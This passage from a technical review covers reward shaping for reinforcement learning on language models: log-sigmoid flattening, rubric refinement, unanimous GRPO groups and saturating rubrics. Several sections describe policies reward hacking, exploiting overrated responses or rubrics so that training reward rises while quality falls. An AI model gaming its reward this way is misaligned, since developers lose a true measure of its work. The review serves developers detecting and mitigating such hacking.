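| 2.0 | 95% | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 98% | 52% | 97% |

Reversing the worst half has little effect, but reversing the best half makes the win rate rise and then fall as training continues, the usual pattern of reward hacking.

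Zhang and colleagues conclude that a scorer that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence. The last column supports this only for fairly large changes to the policy. At a KL divergence of 1.3, such a scorer reaches a win rate of 64%, while a perfect one reaches 90%.

### Rubrics that separate great responses

A rubric can easily fail to separate the best responses, because two great responses may meet the same criteria. To refine a rubric, Zhang and colleagues show a language model two strong responses and ask it to write criteria that capture the difference. They then score a pool of responses with the new rubric, take the top two and repeat. In one example, two responses about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the model added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

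They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on rubrics refined in different ways. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with other strong models added for diversity. The win rates are against a stronger version of the Qwen model. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better, counting ties as errors.

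| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement on strong responses | Agreement on weak responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

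Refining the rubric with one great pair helped more than refining it with one good pair, and mainly improved the rubric's accuracy on strong responses. In longer runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

The results don't prove that accuracy at the top caused all of the improvement. No test used four good pairs, so some of the gain may come from more rounds of refinement. Adding diversity raised the win rates but slightly lowered agreement on strong responses. Using GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the responses could inflate the win rates, although scores on a health benchmark with criteria from experts also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

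### A sigmoid that stalled training

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, trained video generators to produce more realistic motion, using a reward model that had learned to tell real videos from generated ones. When they used the model's sigmoid probability as the reward, the rewards were nearly equal and training effectively stalled. Using the raw scores instead preserved the differences. *SHIFT* still limited the size of the advantages to bound the raw scores' influence.

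This result may reflect the bottom of the range more than the top. A scorer that easily recognizes generated videos gives them all probabilities near 0. For example, two videos with raw scores of −8 and −6 get sigmoid rewards of 0.0003 and 0.0025. The log-sigmoid would have kept almost all of the 2-point gap.

| Score relative to the reference | Slope of the sigmoid | Slope of the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
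| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The sigmoid therefore adds a floor as well as a ceiling, so a disastrous response costs the policy little more than a bad one.

Two other choices explain why the sigmoid worked for Fu and colleagues but not for Ye and colleagues. Fu and colleagues subtracted the score of a reference output from the starting model, so training began where the sigmoid is steepest. Ye and colleagues used no such reference, and they subtracted the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward stayed small. They also kept retraining the scorer on the generator's latest videos, which makes its raw scores harder to exploit.

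### When flattening is worth it

The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* is compatible with flattening the reward, because it compares scorers that rank responses differently but have the same spread of scores. The log-sigmoid keeps the ranking and changes the gaps between scores. This limits the damage when the top responses are ranked wrongly, but it can't correct the ranking.

Whether that protection is worthwhile depends on how often the higher-scoring response is the better one. Take the two responses from the earlier example, with a β of 1, and suppose the original model was equally likely to write either. Training on raw scores raises the probability of the higher-scoring response to 91%, while training on the log-sigmoid leaves it at about 50%. If the scorer orders such pairs correctly 75% of the time, the policy trained on raw scores writes the better response about 70% of the time. If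 the scorer is right only 30% of the time, this falls to 34%, so flattening is better because it keeps the figure at about 50%.

By this measure, flattening the reward helps only where a higher score no longer indicates higher quality, or where the scorer's mistakes do much more harm than its correct scores do good. A scorer can also become less accurate during training, because the policy moves toward responses the scorer overrates.

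High scores can mislead even when a scorer works well on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that correct answers scored higher on average, but incorrect answers' scores often varied more. Suppose scores are normally distributed, correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and equally common incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Then 94% of the answers that score above 4 are wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model placed one long, wrong answer to a mathematics problem at the 99.8th percentile.

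Such failures may be uncommon, though. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. With one of these reward models, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 17.1 percentage points less often than picking one at random.

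Flattening would not have helped in that case, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Gui and colleagues instead used half of the data to choose a smaller N for the risky combinations, and found that this improved results on the other half. Their test was also easier than telling great responses from excellent ones, because each response was either correct or incorrect.

A developer can combine the two approaches by sharpening the scorer first, then flattening the reward above the point where the sharper scorer stops being reliable.

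Flattening one reward can also give too much influence to another. Suppose two responses score 4 and 5 points above the reference for quality, and a separate reward for pleasing the user gives the worse one an extra 0.2. With raw quality scores, the better response leads by 0.8 in total. Applying the log-sigmoid to the quality scores shrinks its quality lead to 0.01, so the more pleasing response wins by 0.19. Applying the log-sigmoid to the total instead would have kept the better response ahead.

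### Flattening only small differences

A scorer may also give different scores to equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles there that year. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

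Their method flattens small score differences throughout the range. It scores each response several times with random parts of the reward model switched off, and uses the variation in those scores to estimate the reward model's uncertainty. It then groups responses whose scores are probably close and gives every response in a group the same reward.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared grouped and raw rewards in 24 tests with four reward models. Grouping improved the result by more than a standard deviation in 10 tests and never worsened it by that much. But this is a lenient standard with only three runs per condition. In one test, average math accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run failed, and the drop counted as no change. On a separate benchmark, grouping made all four reward models somewhat worse at separating good responses from bad ones.

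Simply cutting off extreme scores was less dependable. The researchers trained reward models on a mixture of correct instruction-following and a useless preference for hedging words such as "possibly". The cutoff worked well when 10% of the data rewarded hedging, but failed badly when 20% did.

### Choosing the reference point

The reference sets where the log-sigmoid starts to flatten. If it is too low, the reward flattens while responses are still poor, but if it is too high, almost every response falls on the steep part, so training works much as it would with raw scores.

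The reference score should depend on the prompt. In a Bradley-Terry model, only score differences within a prompt are meaningful, so a score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. When Wang and colleagues used the same reference score for every prompt, the log-sigmoid did worse than raw scores.

For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and set the reference at the 85th percentile, a level the model can already reach but usually doesn't. For harmlessness, they used a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". Fu and colleagues found that a single sampled response works about as well as ten for their sigmoid method.

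When a developer sums several log-sigmoid rewards, the references also act as weights. For example, lowering the reference for harmlessness makes that reward flatten sooner, so training concentrates on helpfulness.

A developer can set the reference by checking where the scorer stops being reliable. The log-sigmoid's slope falls to 0.1 about 2.2 points above the reference. If human comparisons show that higher scores stop predicting better responses 3 points above a typical response's score, the reference should be about 0.8 points above that score, so that the slope is down to 0.1 where the scorer becomes unreliable.

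Choosing where to flatten the reward is harder when the scorer is unreliable. In Fu and colleagues' test, the trouble started at a predicted preference of 0.8, only 1.4 points above the reference response. To make a log-sigmoid reward nearly flat there, the developer has to set the reference 0.8 points below a typical response, which leaves a slope of only 0.31 for typical responses. The policy would then learn more slowly from the start, unless the developer weakened the KL penalty to compensate.

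The developer may also need to move the reference. If the policy's responses score 5 points above the original reference, the slope is 0.007 and the reward barely distinguishes between those responses. Raising the reference by 3 points brings the slope back to 0.12. This is safe only if the scorer can rank the new responses, so the developer should first test the scorer on planted pairs drawn from them.

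## Keeping the signal informative as the system improves

A scorer can lose sensitivity during training even if nobody changes it. At first, the policy writes both good and bad responses, and the good ones score clearly higher. Training then makes high-scoring responses more common, until most of the policy's responses fall in a range where differences in quality barely change the score.

The ideal result of training described earlier shows how progress slows. Let s be 1/β, so that a larger s means a stronger push toward high rewards. The average reward then rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards among the policy's current responses:

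$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_s[r]=\text{Var}_s[r]$$

With a pass/fail reward, each unit of s multiplies the odds of passing by e. A policy that starts with a 50% success rate reaches 73% after one unit, 88% after two, 95% after three and 98% after four. Each unit adds less than the one before because the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, falls from 0.25 to 0.02.

### Accurate reward models that barely separate likely responses

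Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks two responses in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, but the policy's likely responses score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, because the rest of the range covers responses it almost never writes. The order is right, but the policy gains very little reward by moving from one likely response to another.

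Their theorem says that the time T needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$T \;\ge\; c\,\Bigl(\text{average over prompts of } \text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Bigr)^{-1/3}$$

where π₀ is the policy at the start of training, and c depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the model. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores. Low variance makes the first updates small, and the proof shows that it also stops them from growing quickly. The theorem assumes tiny training steps and exact averages over all possible responses, so the researchers also ran experiments.

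In one experiment, a strong existing reward model served as the "true" reward, and five others were trained to imitate it. A sixth kept the true reward's ranking of responses but shrank the gaps between their scores. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but the variance of its scores was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imitations even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

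After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures cover only a handful of reward models, one built to be accurate and slow, so the correlation with accuracy won't usually be negative. Accuracy also mattered more in longer training, where the true reward levelled off sooner with the imitations and reward hacking could make it fall.

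Razin and colleagues also found that the best of four public reward models differed between the language models being trained. Since training changes the policy, a reward model that suits it at the start may not suit it later. Developers should therefore repeatedly measure the spread of reward scores on the current policy's responses during training.

### Unanimous rollout groups

Rollout groups with identical rewards, which give GRPO no training signal, are common when the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails. If each of G responses passes with probability p, the chance that they all pass or all fail is

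$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | All 8 responses agree | All 16 responses agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 80% or 20% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% or 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% |

Many groups are unanimous from the start. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) reports that an untrained Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters got all eight answers right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics questions. Training then moves more groups to the ceiling. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trained agents to operate phone apps, groups whose rewards varied little came to dominate, and most of them had an average reward near 1.

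He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that 28–45% of groups were unanimous when they trained models on mathematics. Ordinary loss and accuracy curves looked stable despite this, but counting the unanimous groups takes no extra computation because GRPO already calculates each group's standard deviation. Across 245 training runs, the share of unanimous groups early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. That figure overstates how much unanimous groups alone hold training back, because the runs also differed in model size and question difficulty. A small model on hard questions would have many unanimous groups and low final accuracy even if the unanimous groups did no harm.

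### Learned skills and unrecorded differences

A policy that earns eight full marks may still have more to learn. It may fail occasionally, or its responses may differ in ways the scorer doesn't record.

| What may lie behind eight full marks | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The policy almost never fails | Sample many more responses and try new questions | Drop the question |
| The policy fails rarely | Sample many more responses | Start from failed partial attempts |
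| The responses differ in quality but score the same | Compare them directly or plant differences | Change the weights or the rubric |

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 mathematics questions from a small reasoning model. The model got all 128 right on 2,455 questions and made between one and seven errors on another 2,147. If its true success rate on a question is 127 in 128, all 16 answers in a group of 16 will be correct 88% of the time. Even 128 correct answers out of 128 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

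### Dropping unanimous groups

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses *dynamic sampling*, which discards groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong and keeps generating until the batch is full. Adding this to the developers' other changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

Discarded responses still take computing time to generate. At a success rate of 95%, the policy has to generate about three groups of eight to get one it can learn from, and at 99% it has to generate about 13. *DAPO* reports little effect on total training time because the model needed fewer steps. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling substantially increased computation and held back further improvement once accuracy had peaked.

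*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that discarding groups concentrates training on questions of medium difficulty. Its method instead generates more responses to hard questions. At a success rate of 5%, eight responses all fail 66% of the time, but 32 responses all fail only 19% of the time. Another option is to predict, before generating any responses, which questions will produce mixed results. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* sorts questions by how many of eight answers the untrained model gets right, then keeps updating its estimate of how much the rewards vary in each category. This removed most unanimous groups in every configuration tested.

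Some methods keep groups in which every answer gets the same score, and add invented rewards. Suppose eight correct answers each score 1, and a developer adds a ninth reward of 0 that belongs to no answer. The mean falls to 0.89, and each real answer gets an advantage of 0.35. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes a version of this, and a similar method from He and colleagues raised accuracy by 4–6 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. But all eight answers get the same advantage, so the method can't favour the better of two correct answers. If a saturated judge gave excellent and mediocre answers the same top score, the method would reinforce them equally.

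### Starting from failed partial attempts

Kim and colleagues looked for a way to train a model on questions it almost always gets right. They took one of the model's rare wrong answers to each question, cut it off at nine points, and had the model continue from each. The model recovered less often when the wrong beginning was longer. For each question, they kept the beginning that gave a success rate closest to 50% and trained the model to continue from there. At a 50% success rate, the rollouts in a group almost never all succeed or all fail.

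| Training data | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 original questions | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved questions | 40.7% |
| The same 2,147 questions, from failed partial attempts | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new questions of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

The nearly solved questions were therefore as useful as new ones once the model started from its own mistakes. Cutting every wrong answer in half worked almost as well (44.3%) without the compute-heavy search for the best place to cut. Adding questions the model hadn't nearly solved reduced the average to 42.3%, possibly because many of them soon became easy too.

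Training made the model better at recovering from errors but worse at continuing sound reasoning. Given the first 30% of a wrong answer, the trained model succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the original model. Given the first 30% of a correct answer, it succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the original. The researchers call this a mild trade-off.

The failed attempts also became less useful as the model improved. Training longer on the same attempts brought no further gain, while collecting new failures raised the average from 44.5% to 45.0%. The experiments tested only one small model on mathematics, and finding rare failures takes many samples. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) generalizes the idea by restarting from points where the outcome is still uncertain. This can also help with questions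 the policy always fails, if it can sometimes succeed when starting from a partial attempt.

Starting from a different point doesn't help when the scorer can't tell the responses apart, because it doesn't change how the scorer rates them.

### Dividing by a tiny spread

When scores are almost tied, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify chance differences, as in the earlier example with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 10. This problem grows during training. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Early in training, the true quality of responses to a prompt, in the judge's units, has a standard deviation of 0.5, so noise makes up 4% of the variance in their scores. Later, the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.05, and noise makes up 80%. The advantages stay about as large as before, so most of the update reflects noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given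 amount of noise, the smallest possible squared error in such an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation makes this minimum error four times as large.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry style reward model, but made little difference with exact pass/fail rewards. Removing it can cause problems when a developer combines several rewards. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model trained to use software tools earned separate rewards for correctness and format. It got the format right 76% of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO, but never when trained without the division.

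A developer can instead skip groups of responses whose spread in scores is no larger than the judge's noise. The developer can measure that noise by scoring the same response several times.

### Shifting weight to criteria with room left

A rubric can still be useful after some of its criteria have saturated. In Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, the weights change during training so that easy criteria count for less once the policy meets them. The judge scores every response in a group on each criterion from 0 to 10. The method then estimates how saturated criterion k is by averaging its scores, giving more influence to responses with higher total rewards, and dividing by 10. If the result is Pₖ, the new weight is proportional to

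$$w_k\,(1-P_k)^2$$

where wₖ is the original weight. (The full formula also adds a small constant to 1 − Pₖ.) Suppose fluency and obeying the user's instructions start with equal weights, and their saturation is 0.95 and 0.5. Their new weights are about 1% and 99%. A response that scores 10 for fluency and 4 for instructions used to beat one that scores 8.5 and 5, by 7.0 to 6.75. It now loses, by about 4.1 to 5.0.

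The researchers compared this with fixed weights on three language models and six benchmarks. The better of two versions of Focal Reward beat the best fixed method in all 18 cases, and average scores rose by 1.4 to 2.5 points. For a 7-billion-parameter model on general tasks, the pass rate on criteria that had been hard for the original model was 47.4% with Focal Reward and 39.2% with fixed weights. The average score over all criteria was nearly the same (8.52 and 8.48, respectively).

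The weights have to keep changing. Huang and colleagues got an average of 48.6 on four general benchmarks when they updated the weights continually, but 46.0 when they computed them once and then froze them, about the same as with ordinary fixed weights (46.1).

Low scores can also mean that a criterion is impossible to meet or that the judge misapplies it. Focal Reward would then weight that criterion most heavily, so a developer should check a few responses by hand when one criterion has most of the weight. If every response gets full marks on every criterion, changing the weights can't separate them.

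### Rewriting the rubric when scores saturate

At that point, the rubric needs new criteria. The earlier method of refining rubrics on pairs of great responses can supply them, but the developer also has to decide when to revise the rubric. *RARE* (2026) tracked the original criteria while training models to write video scripts. As training continued, a growing number of the criteria had at least once given full credit to all eight scripts in a group. It then trained two copies of the same model, one with the original rubric and one with a revised one. The revised rubric led to higher final scores in all three styles of video.

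Rubrics rewritten on a fixed schedule may change too early or too late. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, studied this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that both answers prompts and writes the rubrics for judging the answers. A smaller, unchanging model applies the rubrics. They alternated fixed-length phases of training the model to answer and training it to write rubrics, following an earlier method called EvoLM. On 100 test prompts, the share of groups with identical scores stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000, with a margin of error of about 10 points on that last figure. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training.

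Their own method, RACE, first checks why a group's scores are flat. It counts a group as flat if the standard deviation of its scores is very small (initially 0.03 or less on a 0-to-1 scale) or if at least 70% of pairs tie. It then measures how varied the responses are, using the share of three-token sequences that are unique and the average distance between the responses' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning).

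| Scores | Responses | What RACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out | Any | Trains the policy on the group |
| Flat | Nearly identical by both measures | Skips the group |
| Flat | Varied | Skips the group and saves two responses for rubric training |

This is a sensible first check, but varied responses can be equally good, and RACE would then blame the rubric for a correct tie.

The two saved responses are the highest- and lowest-scoring in the group. To train the rubric writer, RACE has it propose several new rubrics and rewards those that separate the two responses in the same order as before. The reward reaches its maximum when the new gap equals the old gap or 0.05, whichever is larger, so separating the responses more widely adds nothing to the reward. If the old order was wrong, the rubric writer learns to reproduce it.

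RACE switches between training the policy and training the rubric writer according to their scores. During policy training, it tracks a running average of the share of groups with high scores and little spread. When this average reaches a threshold, initially 40%, RACE starts training the rubric writer. It returns to the policy when the rubric writer's average reward over the last five steps is no more than 0.005 above the average for the previous five. RACE adjusts the thresholds to keep policy phases near 25 steps and rubric phases near 12. Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, which suggests the policy was saturating its rubrics sooner.

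RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks and EvoLM averaged 71.3, with RACE scoring higher on all eight. Both methods used 500 policy updates, but RACE used 200 rubric updates and EvoLM used 500. When Chen and colleagues kept the test for flat groups but returned to a fixed schedule, the average fell to 71.3, so the switching rule seems important. But the average also fell to 71.4 when they shortened the target phases, or when they aimed to skip 10% of groups instead of 20%. Most of the advantage therefore depends on choosing good settings.

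The method slowed saturation but didn't stop it. Over all of training, 24.5% of RACE's groups had identical scores, and in 95.5% of those, every response scored at least 0.8. The average standard deviation within groups also fell from 0.073 to 0.064.

The benchmark results also support Razin and colleagues' warning about accuracy. An ordinary reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2, while RACE's rubrics scored 49.2. But the policy trained with that reward model averaged 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, the lowest of all the methods.

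### Comparing scores after the measure changes

Changing a rubric or its weights changes what a score means. Suppose a policy averages 0.90 under an old rubric, and a later version averages 0.75 under a harder one. The drop doesn't show whether the policy improved. If the earlier version scores 0.60 under the new rubric, the later version is better by that rubric. Developers should save earlier versions of the policy, or at least their responses, and score them again whenever the rubric or its weights change. Bridging items serve the same purpose when raters switch scales.

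A small change in grading procedure can affect a score more than months of progress. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Chen and colleagues report a score of 38.8 for a model trained on the fixed schedule, and 77.6 for their reproduction of EvoLM when they graded only its final answers. The usual procedure also grades the model's written reasoning, which can break a rule that the final answer obeys, and this difference probably explains most of the gap. RACE scored 78.2 when graded only on its final answers, so its score is comparable to 77.6 but not to 38.8.

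Re-scoring old responses with the new rubric isn't enough, because the policy trains on that rubric and may learn to exploit it. Developers also need a *held-out test* whose prompts, criteria and judge stay fixed and play no part in training. *MetaRubric* (2026) adds to the earlier evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues by reporting that a Qwen model's training reward on medical questions rose while a separate panel of judges found that the model met less of the rubric.

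Scores on a held-out test can also reach the ceiling, so the developer should add harder questions before that happens, while results on the old and new questions can still be compared.
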